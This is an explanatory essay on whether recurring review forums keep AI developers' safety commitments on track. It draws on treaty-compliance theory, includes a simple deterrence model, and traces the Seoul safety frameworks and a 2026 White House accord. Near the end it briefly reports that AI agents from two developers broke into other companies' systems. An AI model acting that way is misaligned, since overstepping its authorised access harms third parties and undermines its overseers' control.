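# Do recurring public reviews keep AI commitments on track?

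## What review forums are and how to judge them

In AI governance, a commitment is a public promise by a company or government to do, or refrain from, a stated thing. Since 2023 the developers of the most capable AI models have promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and hold back any model whose risks they cannot control. Most of these promises are voluntary, and companies face no penalty for ignoring a voluntary promise, as Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The prospect of later scrutiny, at the next summit, in an annual report or in a published scorecard, often takes the place of a penalty. A review forum is a recurring public meeting or publication in which someone reports or examines progress on earlier commitments. Such forums may find broken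 promises and get them fixed, or they may become routines that change little.

A recurring meeting is not always a review. The six AI companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 agreed to meet regularly to set standards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Those meetings will be a review forum only if someone reports there on whether the companies have kept the accord.

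The wording of a promise also limits what any forum can do with it. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and "to work toward information sharing", according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It is easy to tell which companies missed the publishing deadline, but much harder to say what would break a promise to work toward information sharing.

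### Five forms of review

Governments bring the signatories of earlier promises back together at a follow-up summit, which serves as a deadline. The companies supply the information by publishing what they promised to. The Seoul signatories did not appoint anyone to judge whether they kept their commitments, and agreed only to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing this. A company that misses the deadline may be embarrassed, but only if someone points it out.

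At a treaty review conference, the member states give evidence about their own and each other's compliance, and they also judge it. Every five years, members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty try to agree on a declaration assessing how far they have carried out the treaty, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. An agreed declaration can recommend further steps, but it requires consensus, so any member can block it. The 2026 conference ended without an agreed declaration, according to the United Nations' *NPT 2026* page.

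In a periodic self-report, the party that made the commitment writes its own account of compliance, without needing a meeting. The Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative with a code of conduct for AI developers, uses this method. Organisations fill in a standard form about their own practices, and the OECD, an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, publishes the answers and analyses them together. The first round brought in 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Participation is voluntary, so a company with poor compliance to report can decline to file.

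Peer review is the examination of one member's compliance by other members of the same agreement. Its ultimate goal is to help the reviewed state improve, according to Pagani's *Peer Review*, a study of the practice at the OECD. The procedure can be demanding, as in the OECD's monitoring of its Anti-Bribery Convention, which has 46 parties. The reviewed country answers a questionnaire and then hosts a visit of two to four days by the OECD's secretariat and lead examiners from two other member countries, who also hear from businesses and civil society. The whole group then adopts the report by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot veto it, as the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* page explains. The country must report back in writing within 24 months. If it continues to fall short, the group can write to its ministers, send a high-level mission, issue a public statement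 or, after a confidential warning, announce that companies from that country may deserve closer scrutiny from their business partners. This description comes from the OECD (2024) itself, and it shows which powers the group has but not how often it uses them.

The United Nations runs a milder version for human rights, called the Universal Periodic Review. Hilary Charlesworth and Emma Larking, researchers at the Australian National University, described it in a 2015 interview, Allegra Laboratory's *Charlesworth and Larking discuss their new book*. Each of the 193 member states submits a report, UN officials add material from other sources, and other governments ask questions and make recommendations. The outcome document lists which recommendations the state supports and which it does not, and the state is responsible for implementing those it has accepted. A government cannot stop its peers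 from criticising it, but it chooses most of what it must answer for at the next review.

The last form is the outside scorecard, in which researchers or campaign groups grade companies, usually from public documents. For the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence covering 37 indicators. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, supplemented the public record with a survey. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that four of the nine companies did not respond. The graders' only power over the companies is publicity.

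Scorecards also differ in what they grade. The Index panel used absolute standards of performance. It gave an F to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, but DeepSeek had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a safety framework, so the F doesn't show that it broke a promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the text of companies' policies against set criteria, such as whether a company has said how much risk it will accept. A company could do well on that measure and then ignore its own policy. Wang and colleagues came closest to grading compliance, by looking for public evidence that companies had done what they promised the White House in 2023. A zero in their scoring can still mean either that a company did nothing or that it did the work without publishing anything about it.

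### Safety frameworks and verification

Many of the promises under review are in safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they will test for and manage severe risks from their most capable models. The core of a framework is usually what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls an "if-then commitment", a promise to apply a stated safeguard if tests show that a model has reached some dangerous capability. For example, a company might promise to tighten security and monitor use in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices build a biological weapon.

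Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them included conditions for halting the deployment of a model, and eight included conditions for halting its development. All twelve provided for updates to the policy, so the standard that companies are reviewed against can change between reviews. Frameworks are also becoming less voluntary. A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one.

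Verification means checking a claim against evidence that the party being checked does not control, so a company's own report that it followed its framework is only a self-report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification more simply, as confirming whether a specific claim or commitment is true, but its argument for audits depends on who controls the evidence. It says that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a safety test, and that outsiders cannot tell from them whether a company softened or withheld bad results. An auditor therefore needs internal records, access to the models and interviews with staff.

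Verification comes in degrees, because the internal records an auditor checks also come from the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides, and the auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest. In January 2026 they judged that the best existing practice was at the lowest level and that the top two levels were not yet feasible. The scorecards fit awkwardly into this scheme because their graders are independent but mostly read what the companies chose to publish.

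### Four tests

The fact that a review took place, or that every signatory filed a report, is very weak evidence that the review worked. Four tests provide better evidence.

A review surfaces a failure when it is the first to make public a specific broken commitment and who broke it. A reference to "uneven progress among signatories" in a communiqué doesn't count, because it identifies neither. If a journalist or a former employee revealed the failure earlier, they surfaced it, even if the forum helped spread the news.

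Correction means that the company afterwards did what it had promised, rather than just promising it again. Some breaches can be only partly repaired, since results published two months after a model's release don't help the people who relied on the model in the meantime. In those cases, the company's conduct at its next release is better evidence of correction.

The third test, added effect, is whether the company would have kept the promise without the review. It may already have been doing what it promised, or a large customer may have insisted on it. A framework published under California's law is poor evidence that a summit had an effect. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment after six months, partly to make clear whether they changed anything they would otherwise have done, but a company's own word is weak evidence of this. Comparing the company with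 similar ones that faced no review, or with itself before the review began, would give a better answer, but good comparisons are scarce because there are so few frontier developers.

The last test is strength, meaning whether the promise still requires as much as it originally did. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally when a model came near a danger line. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approaches if they gave their reasons in public updates, so a change is not in itself a breach. But a company can also make a silent revision, which is a material change to a published commitment that the company does not identify when it describes the revision. *Silent Revision* (2026) documents a borderline case in which Anthropic dropped a commitment about deleting model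 weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The company announced that it was removing hard unilateral commitments as a class but did not identify that one.

An invented case shows how a forum can pass one test but not another. Suppose a developer called Halden pledges to publish test results before each release, and an outside group scores the pledge every November. In the first year, Halden releases three models and publishes results for two. The scorers compare release dates with publication dates, find the gap, which nobody had remarked on before, and name the company and the model. The forum passes the surfacing test, but it has caught only a missing document. The scorers would need Halden's internal records to learn whether the published results were complete.

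Three weeks later, Halden publishes the missing results, which counts as a correction, though a late one. But suppose Halden's largest customer had already made those results a condition of renewing its contract. Halden would then have published them in December whatever the scorers wrote, so the forum would meet the criterion of correction but not that of added effect.

In March Halden rewrites the pledge to cover only "major" releases, and Halden decides which releases are major. It releases four models that year, calls two of them minor and publishes results for the other two. A scorer who grades against the current wording records full compliance, so the published score rises from two out of three the year before because the pledge is weaker. A scorer who kept the old wording records two out of four.

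The opposite can also happen. A rival of Halden's might publish on time every year because it feared appearing in the November scorecard. The forum would then never find a failure to report, even though it had changed the rival's conduct more than Halden's.

### Signs of ritualism

Charlesworth and Larking use the term ritualism to mean taking part in review procedures while ignoring their purpose. They borrow it from the sociologist Robert Merton, who used it for one of five ways people adapt to their society's values. They told Allegra Laboratory that a government may submit its human rights reports and attend the meetings while remaining indifferent to human rights, or even reluctant to improve them. They do not equate ritualism with failure, because having to give a regular public account can change a state's conduct even when the state joined for the wrong reasons.

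Outsiders can use a forum's agendas, minutes and closing documents to check whether it discussed the reports its members filed or merely received them. They cannot observe indifference, because it is a state of mind.

A second possible sign of ritualism is a run of reviews with no named failures. This sign is ambiguous, as Halden's punctual rival illustrates. It indicates ritualism only when other sources, such as the press, court records or researchers, show that members were breaking promises at the time.

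The easiest warning sign to check is an old promise restated as a new one. If a pledge made at one summit reappears reworded at the next, with no account of what happened to it in between, the forum has made an announcement instead of conducting a review. Anyone can check this by comparing the two texts, without inside access.

Most kinds of evidence on review forums address some of the four tests more directly than others. Theory is different because it can only predict when a review should pass them.

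| Kind of evidence | Surfacing | Correction | Added effect | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Prediction only | Prediction only | Prediction only | Prediction only |
| Record of follow-up meetings | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Outside scoring | Yes, from public documents | If repeated | Rarely | If scorers keep the old wording |
| Comparison of successive policy texts | Unannounced changes only | No | No | Yes |
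| Self-reports | Rarely | On the company's word | No | Partly |
| Checked reports | Yes | If the reviewer returns | Rarely | Partly |
| Arms-control case histories | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Statistical studies from other fields | Rarely | On average | Yes, with a good comparison group | Rarely |

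## Theories of why public review might work or fail

Most theory about public review comes from the study of treaties. Usually no court or police force can make a state keep a treaty it has signed, and AI companies that sign voluntary commitments are in much the same position. Scholars of treaties disagree mainly about why states break their promises, and their explanations determine what they expect review to achieve.

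### Accident or calculation

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that states seldom break treaties deliberately, and that most breaches result from vague wording, lack of capacity and the time that large changes take. Negotiators often settle on vague wording because they cannot agree on anything more precise, and governments later interpret it differently in good faith. Capacity matters because many treaties require a government to change what other people do. A state that promises to cut sulphur emissions has to regulate its power stations and drivers, which takes money and technical knowledge. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half its members had fully met their duty to report yearly consumption. Experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without help.

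If most breaches happen this way, punishment does little good. Chayes and Chayes recommended better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about what each party is doing. They said the usual method of enforcement is "jawboning", or talking a state into compliance. Other members ask the state to explain its suspicious conduct, then examine the explanation in public and in private. They clear up misunderstandings and offer help where the state lacks the means to comply. Once the state has no excuses left, it must either comply or openly defy the rule, which is uncomfortable even for a powerful government.

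Their main example is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 treaty on anti-missile defences allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, and this one stood about 700 kilometres from the border. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. After years of American complaints, it admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. But the United States had also tied the dispute to progress on future arms agreements, so embarrassment was not the only pressure on the Soviet government.

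In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom called this the managerial school. They accepted that compliance was high but doubted that it meant much. They imagined a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent. She hears no more wrong notes from its orchestra than from one in a rival district that kept its rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsing wastes money. But her district's orchestra may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

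Downs and colleagues define the depth of a promise as how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. They modelled two countries that both start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Both gain from a mutual cut, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies, so only the threat of a return to high tariffs sustains the agreement. A 5 per cent cut holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits, and even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Those figures depend on the assumptions, including how much each country values the future, but the general result is that deeper promises need heavier penalties.

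History gives this argument some support. The SALT II arms agreement allowed the superpowers to increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent, roughly what they already planned. In trade, governments strengthened enforcement as their promises became more demanding. Under the old GATT system, either party to a dispute could block the ruling, whereas under its successor, the World Trade Organization, a ruling stands unless every member agrees to reject it. Chayes and Chayes themselves mention an extreme case of a shallow promise, in which whaling states kept fully to their quotas while the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

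Downs and colleagues also conceded that the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War required deep cuts without providing for enforcement, though the Soviet political system was changing so fast that it is hard to say what would have happened without the treaties. They also thought that new technology, changing prices and new ideas had done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

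Both camps cite oil tankers as evidence. For more than twenty years an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and captains widely ignored it because hardly anyone could check. In 1978 governments began requiring separate ballast tanks on new ships instead, and compliance rose to almost 100 per cent. Chayes and Chayes stress that port officials could easily see whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues stress that officials could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Breaches became visible and expensive at the same time, so it's impossible to tell from this case which mattered more.

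Much the same dispute applies to AI. The Seoul signatories' promise about information sharing is vague enough to cause honest disagreement, and a small developer might lack the staff to test a model for biological risks. A forum that asked for explanations and offered help could do some good in both cases. But a promise is shallow if a company can keep it by publishing a policy it had already drafted, and a perfect record on such promises would be little evidence that companies would keep a very deep one, such as a promise to stop developing a model while rivals press ahead.

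### Reputation and deadlines

A review forum doesn't need its own penalties if others will impose them. Xinyuan Dai traces this idea to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a model in which each side gains by cheating in any one round but may lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. International institutions help by telling the parties who has complied. States can then reward or punish one another, and a state with a bad record may find it harder to make its next agreement. Dai complained that scholars had made little effort to explain how institutions get this information. Unlike most human rights treaties, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has inspectors.

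Information is also of little use if nobody acts on it. Downs and colleagues cite an article by Fred Iklé whose title raises this problem, "After Detection—What?" For an AI company, the people who might act include customers, employees, investors and legislators. A bank choosing a supplier may care a lot about a broken security promise, but a user who wants the most capable chatbot may not. The same finding could therefore badly hurt one company and barely affect another.

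The deadline account is simpler. A meeting with a fixed date may change conduct before anyone has reviewed anything, because people have to turn up with something to show. Chayes and Chayes observe that governments save their limited attention for urgent matters, though they don't set out the deadline account as a theory. A date makes a matter urgent, and it gives officials inside a government or company a reason to demand a decision from colleagues who would rather put it off.

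Their account of the 1989 ban on ivory trading illustrates how this can work. Members of the convention on trade in endangered species had voted for the ban, but any member could opt out by entering a reservation. On the last day of the conference, Japan, a major ivory trader, announced that it would not opt out. The head of its Environment Agency spoke of avoiding isolation. The United States had also hinted at trade sanctions, and there was talk of rejecting Japan's offer to host the next meeting. The conference's closing date explains the timing of Japan's decision better than its content.

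Deadlines suit promises that a company can finish, such as the Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks. They are less useful for continuing duties, such as protecting a model from theft, which a company can neglect once the meeting is over. A company in a hurry can also meet a deadline by publishing a document with little substance.

### How review becomes routine

Merton originally applied the idea of ritualism to individuals. In his account, ritualists stick to a society's approved means but lose sight of its goals, conformists accept both, and innovators pursue the goals by other means, sometimes criminal ones.

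Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007) found much the same behaviour among organisations in *Regulating Aged Care*, their study of nursing home inspection in the United States, England and Australia. American inspectors had told one very bad home to put goals in its residents' care plans. The staff complied with goals such as having a resident smoke in his room on only three days a week. The inspectors thought the home should probably close, but they responded weakly because a lawyer had recently given them a hard time over another case and they did not want to repeat that.

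A checklist can grow too long to be useful even if nobody wants a bad system. When a scandal breaks, campaigners want a quick result and politicians want to look tough, and a new rule satisfies both at almost no cost. The industry may also ask for more detailed rules, because vague ones let inspectors treat similar homes differently. By the late 1980s, American nursing home inspectors in most states had around a thousand standards to check. They could not check them all, so they wrote up the problems they had noticed and ticked "met" for the rest, often without reading them. Australian inspectors had 31 broad standards and discussed the evidence on each one. Separate Australian raters had agreement scores of 0.93 to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, while agreement among American inspectors was extremely low. A longer checklist of AI safety indicators could likewise make a review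 look more rigorous while leaving less time to investigate each indicator.

Charlesworth and Larking told Allegra Laboratory in 2015 that no country had refused to take part in the UN's human rights review. Countries might all attend because the review is a ritual that requires little of them, but Charlesworth and Larking also reported that states tend to take criticism from other states more seriously than criticism from expert committees. *State Human Rights Performance and Recommendations under the Universal Periodic Review* (2019) found that states with worse records on civil and political rights generally receive more recommendations. A review can therefore identify the right offenders even if some of them take part only for show.

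The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described a related problem, decoupling, in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures, such as committees and policies, because outsiders expect them. These structures bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work. To protect that legitimacy, organisations keep the formal structures separate from what staff do day to day. They also avoid close inspection, which might expose the gap, and rely instead on what Meyer and Rowan called "a logic of confidence and good faith".

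Ritualists at least carry out the procedure, but in a decoupled organisation the procedure may not affect the decisions that matter. An AI company might have a safety committee that meets every month and keeps careful minutes, while a few executives decide on releases without reading the minutes. The executives might still decide well, but a reviewer who sees only the published policy could not tell.

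Later scholars have questioned whether a gap between policy and practice can last. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* describes growing pressure on organisations to do what their policies say. A different gap may remain, in which staff faithfully carry out a policy that does little for its purpose. A company could run every safety test it had promised and learn almost nothing about the danger the tests were meant to assess.

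### A simple model

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. It treats a company as purely calculating, and it covers a single promise. Keeping the promise costs the company C. If the company breaks it, someone detects the breach with probability p. The forum then names the company with probability q, and the publicity costs the company L. The company keeps its promise if

C < p × q × L

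Suppose C is 10, L is 100, p is 0.5 and q is 0.4. The expected loss from a breach is 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20, which is more than the 10 it costs to comply, so the company keeps its promise.

Suppose the forum adopts a consensus rule. The company's allies can usually veto a critical finding, so q falls to 0.1. The expected loss drops to 5, and the company breaks its promise. Better monitoring does not solve the problem, because raising p to 0.9 increases the expected loss only to 9. Even certain detection would raise it only to 10, which equals the cost of complying. With p at its original 0.5, q would have to be above 0.2 for the expected loss to exceed that cost.

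The model also reproduces the argument about depth. Without the veto, the forum can secure a promise that costs 10 but not one that costs 25. A company under pressure can also rewrite the promise to make it cheaper, which lowers C, or make it so vague that nobody can tell whether it has been broken, which lowers q.

Nobody can measure these quantities well for a real company. Chayes and Chayes made the same objection to economists who would set enforcement spending by comparing its costs and benefits. The model is more useful for working out which reforms could make a difference, though it leaves a lot out there too.

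The model does not account for good faith. Many organisations follow a rule because it is the rule, and Chayes and Chayes point out that recalculating every commitment would take time and resources. A company like that may keep its promise even when p × q × L is close to zero, and heavy-handed review might even lead it to start making that calculation. The model also leaves out companies that lack the skills to do what they promised, which a bigger penalty won't give them.

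The model also leaves out learning. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) takes three conditions of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: outsiders can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences. Observation corresponds roughly to p and consequences to L, but the model reduces the demand for a justification to a yes-or-no chance of being named. In a real discussion, the company might learn how a competitor runs the same test more cheaply. Its C would then fall, and it might comply even though the forum had become no more threatening.

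The interval between reviews can matter as much as the veto. Suppose the 10 is a yearly cost and p, q and L keep their original values. With yearly reviews, the company saves 10 by breaking its promise and expects to lose 20. With a review every five years, it saves 50 before anyone names the breach, so an expected loss of 20 no longer deters it. Outsiders would also have more time to notice the breach, but in this example even certain detection would raise the expected loss only to 40.

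Bad publicity may also come from outside the forum. If journalists would expose a detected breach with probability 0.3, the company already expects to lose 15 by breaking its promise, so it keeps the promise even without a forum. The forum then has no added effect, however good its procedures. L also depends on what other companies do, because a company named as the only offender has more to lose than one of nine.

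### Where the predictions differ

Chayes and Chayes thought that no statistics could show whether states generally keep their treaties or do so only when it suits them, and they regarded both views as working assumptions. The theories also disagree on several narrower predictions, which are easier to test.

The most direct way to test these theories is to look at which promises companies break. If the managerial theory is right, most breaches should involve vague or technically difficult promises and companies with few resources, and breaches should become rarer once someone clarifies the wording or offers help. The enforcement theory predicts breaches wherever compliance is expensive, even if the wording is clear and the company is rich. A leading developer's promise to delay a profitable release would be a good case for telling the two theories apart. Where compliance is high, researchers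 can check whether companies were already doing what they promised before they promised it. If they were, that supports Downs and colleagues.

If the deadline account is right, there should be a rush of publications and decisions shortly before each meeting and very few afterwards, and postponing a meeting should postpone the work. A company that acts out of good faith, or because a customer insists, should not show this pattern.

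If reputation drives companies' behavior, they should respond most when the people they depend on are paying attention, and they should keep visible promises better than hidden ones. Decoupling would also produce a gap between visible and hidden conduct, so the gap alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations. A better test is how a company responds after an auditor with inside access exposes a hidden breach. A company worried about its reputation should change the practice, at least while people are watching. Under ritualism or decoupling, the company is more likely to add a policy or reporting requirement, and the auditor will find the same practice on the next visit.

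Under the p × q × L model, better monitoring should change conduct only slightly where members can veto criticism, and removing the veto should have a larger effect even if monitoring stays the same. The managerial theory gives less reason to expect this difference, because members can question and help a company in private without agreeing to name it publicly.

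## What follow-up meetings did with earlier AI promises

The AI summits are the closest thing AI governance has to a treaty review conference. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The next three took place in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026), and Switzerland plans to host another in Geneva in 2027. Governments or companies made promises at each of the first four. The simplest way to check whether a summit reviewed earlier promises is to look in its closing documents for a promise made at the previous summit.

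### From one summit to the next

The governments at Bletchley had no earlier summit to review. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Several governments and leading developers also agreed that governments should help test the next generation of models before release. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, presented this agreement as one of the summit's main results.

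In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the companies had not given Britain's new AI Safety Institute that kind of access, with Google DeepMind a partial exception. The Seoul summit opened less than a month later, but its closing documents do not list the companies that had opened their models to government testers. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to consider the results of outside tests, including tests by their home governments, "as appropriate". This restated an old promise as a new one, which is a warning sign of ritualism, and weakened its wording. OpenAI and Anthropic partly repaired the lapse in August 2024, when they agreed to give the American government's safety institute access to new models before release, but they did so in bilateral deals rather than at a summit.

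The promises made in Seoul were due by the Paris summit. In their closing statement, governments commended the two earlier summits and wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there", but they did not list who had kept them. The United States and Britain had signed the main documents at both earlier summits, but neither signed the Paris statement. The British government complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety.

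In New Delhi, companies made new voluntary promises to share aggregated data about how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Neither these promises nor the governments' declaration addressed which Seoul signatories had still not delivered their promised frameworks.

One product of Bletchley did continue through every change of host. Governments there commissioned a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, now called the International AI Safety Report. An interim version came out just before Seoul, and full versions came out before Paris and New Delhi. The report had a named chair, a permanent staff and a deadline. It also required very little of the governments and bound them to nothing, so its continuation is weak evidence that the summits could have enforced a more demanding promise.

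The United Nations has since started a recurring meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first held in Geneva in July 2026. Under the General Assembly resolution that created it, the co-chairs write a summary of each discussion. The resolution covers sharing good practice and looking for common ground, but it does not assign the Dialogue to examine whether a particular company or government has kept a promise.

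### The promise to publish safety frameworks

The Seoul companies' promise to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit is the easiest to trace, because it had a deadline and called for a public document. The summit organisers did not keep a public record of which companies met it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists what companies have published, and The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, tracks the signatories.

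METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twenty companies, the original sixteen and four that joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published a framework and six had not. METR counts IBM and Samsung separately, because IBM had summarised its existing practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The companies' publication dates show which of them met the deadline.

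| When the framework came out | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Summer 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| 3 to 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft) |
| By March 2025 | Nvidia |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

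Eleven of the twenty were therefore on time, if xAI's draft counts. Nvidia was a few weeks late at most. The count depends a little on which companies are included. The British government added the companies beyond the original sixteen to its published list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, according to its web page on the commitments. Some of them may therefore have had much less time than the others. Among the original sixteen, ten published a framework, two published something else and four published nothing.

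The dates fit well with the idea that reviews work by setting deadlines. Six companies published within eight days, after only two had done so in more than eight months. Publication stopped after the summit. METR counted twelve companies in March 2025 and still twelve in December, so apart from Nvidia, no company that had missed the deadline published later that year. The deadline seems to have prompted companies that were willing to publish but had not yet done so. It had no visible effect on the rest, and the next summit did not set them a new date.

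Downs and colleagues would point to the top row of the table. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind days before the Seoul summit. The promise to publish therefore required almost nothing new from these three companies, whose models are among those that matter most.

The reasons six companies published nothing are harder to identify. The managerial explanation, that they lacked the means, does not fit very well. Magic, a small start-up, published within about two months of the Seoul summit, while Mistral, which has raised billions of euros, and the Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, published nothing. Mistral was also the best-known AI company in France, which hosted the deadline summit, so the French government was well placed to ask about the missing document. Inflection AI's case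 is different because most of its staff had left for Microsoft before the Seoul summit, and the company turned to selling AI services to businesses. A framework for the most dangerous models may have had little left to apply to, but in a working review, someone would at least have asked the company to say so.

METR describes its list as an aid to comparison and critique and does not endorse what the documents contain. The documents varied greatly in quality, which outside scorers have graded. The list still recorded which companies had published, a task that might have been expected of the Paris summit. Anyone could use it to see which companies had not delivered, but METR had no standing to ask them why.

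### The promise to propose risk thresholds

In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union also promised to work on thresholds for severe risk, the points at which a model would be too dangerous without extra safeguards. They aimed to develop proposals with companies, researchers and civil society in time for the Paris summit.

The OECD then ran a public consultation on risk thresholds in the summer of 2024, and in November the British institute held a conference in San Francisco for companies writing frameworks. But the governments did not publish a joint set of thresholds before the Paris summit, and the Paris statement contains neither thresholds nor an explanation of what happened to the proposals.

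This lapse attracted much less attention than the missing frameworks, partly because ministers had announced a shared aim, which no single government could be blamed for missing. A list like METR's would have had only one entry. Meanwhile, the companies had promised to set their own thresholds, and the published frameworks contain some, so in practice the developers decided how much risk was too much.

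The nearest substitute came from California's legislature, which passed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. It requires developers to assess their models against that definition but does not set a probability at which they must stop.

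### Who noticed the later failures

The Seoul companies promised to publish a framework and to be open about how they were carrying out their commitments. Two disputes in 2025 tested the promise of openness, and in both, outsiders raised concerns between summits.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a short document describing a model's tests and limits. TechCrunch reported the missing card on 3 April. A Google executive told the site that the company considered the release "experimental" and would publish the card later. The card appeared in mid-April, about three weeks after the public began using the model, and critics said it lacked detail. The case resembles the invented one of Halden and its "major" releases.

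In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful models, organised the letter. A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked its models.

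Journalists had reported the failure almost five months before the letter. The letter turned a complaint about one late document into a public charge that Google had broken an international promise, which the Paris summit's organisers had never made against anyone. Whether the charge was correct depends on the wording of the Seoul commitments. The companies did not promise to publish test results on the day of release, so Google could argue that a model card published three weeks later was still public transparency. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card at launch. That is better evidence that Google changed its practice than the late card was, but by then Google had also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and had reasons besides the letter to publish on time.

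xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the Paris deadline only in a narrow sense. The framework it published in February 2025 was a draft, it applied to future models that the company was not yet developing, and xAI said it would issue a revised version within three months. The date passed in May without a new version or an explanation. The Midas Project pointed this out, and TechCrunch reported it. xAI did not publicly answer the criticism at the time, but it published a full framework on 20 August, about three months late.

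The Midas Project therefore exposed the failure, but it is much less certain that it had any further effect. In July 2025 xAI had said it would sign the safety chapter of the European code, which requires companies to write a framework, and the European rules for such models took effect at the start of August. xAI may have finished its framework because of the Midas Project, because of the European requirements, or because it had always meant to and was running late.

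### The White House accord and its first deadlines

The American government did more to follow up its AI accord than any summit did to follow up its commitments. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term the administration now uses for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

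The accord is two pages long. As Mascellino describes it, companies that train and deploy the most capable models should set up four layers of control:

- internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developers intend, and to keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team to check that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls
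- an independent committee of the board to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors and to make sure that repairs happen

All six companies that signed the accord had already signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework, though some did so late or only in draft. Amazon and Microsoft had also done both but did not sign the accord, and neither did any company that still owed a framework. The accord therefore included only developers that had already kept an earlier promise, and it changed nothing for those that stayed out.

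The White House's safety agreement with major AI developers had no dates or penalties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start. Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, told NPR that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. OpenAI was by then facing a class action over a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which shows that a court may examine a company's conduct before any review forum does.

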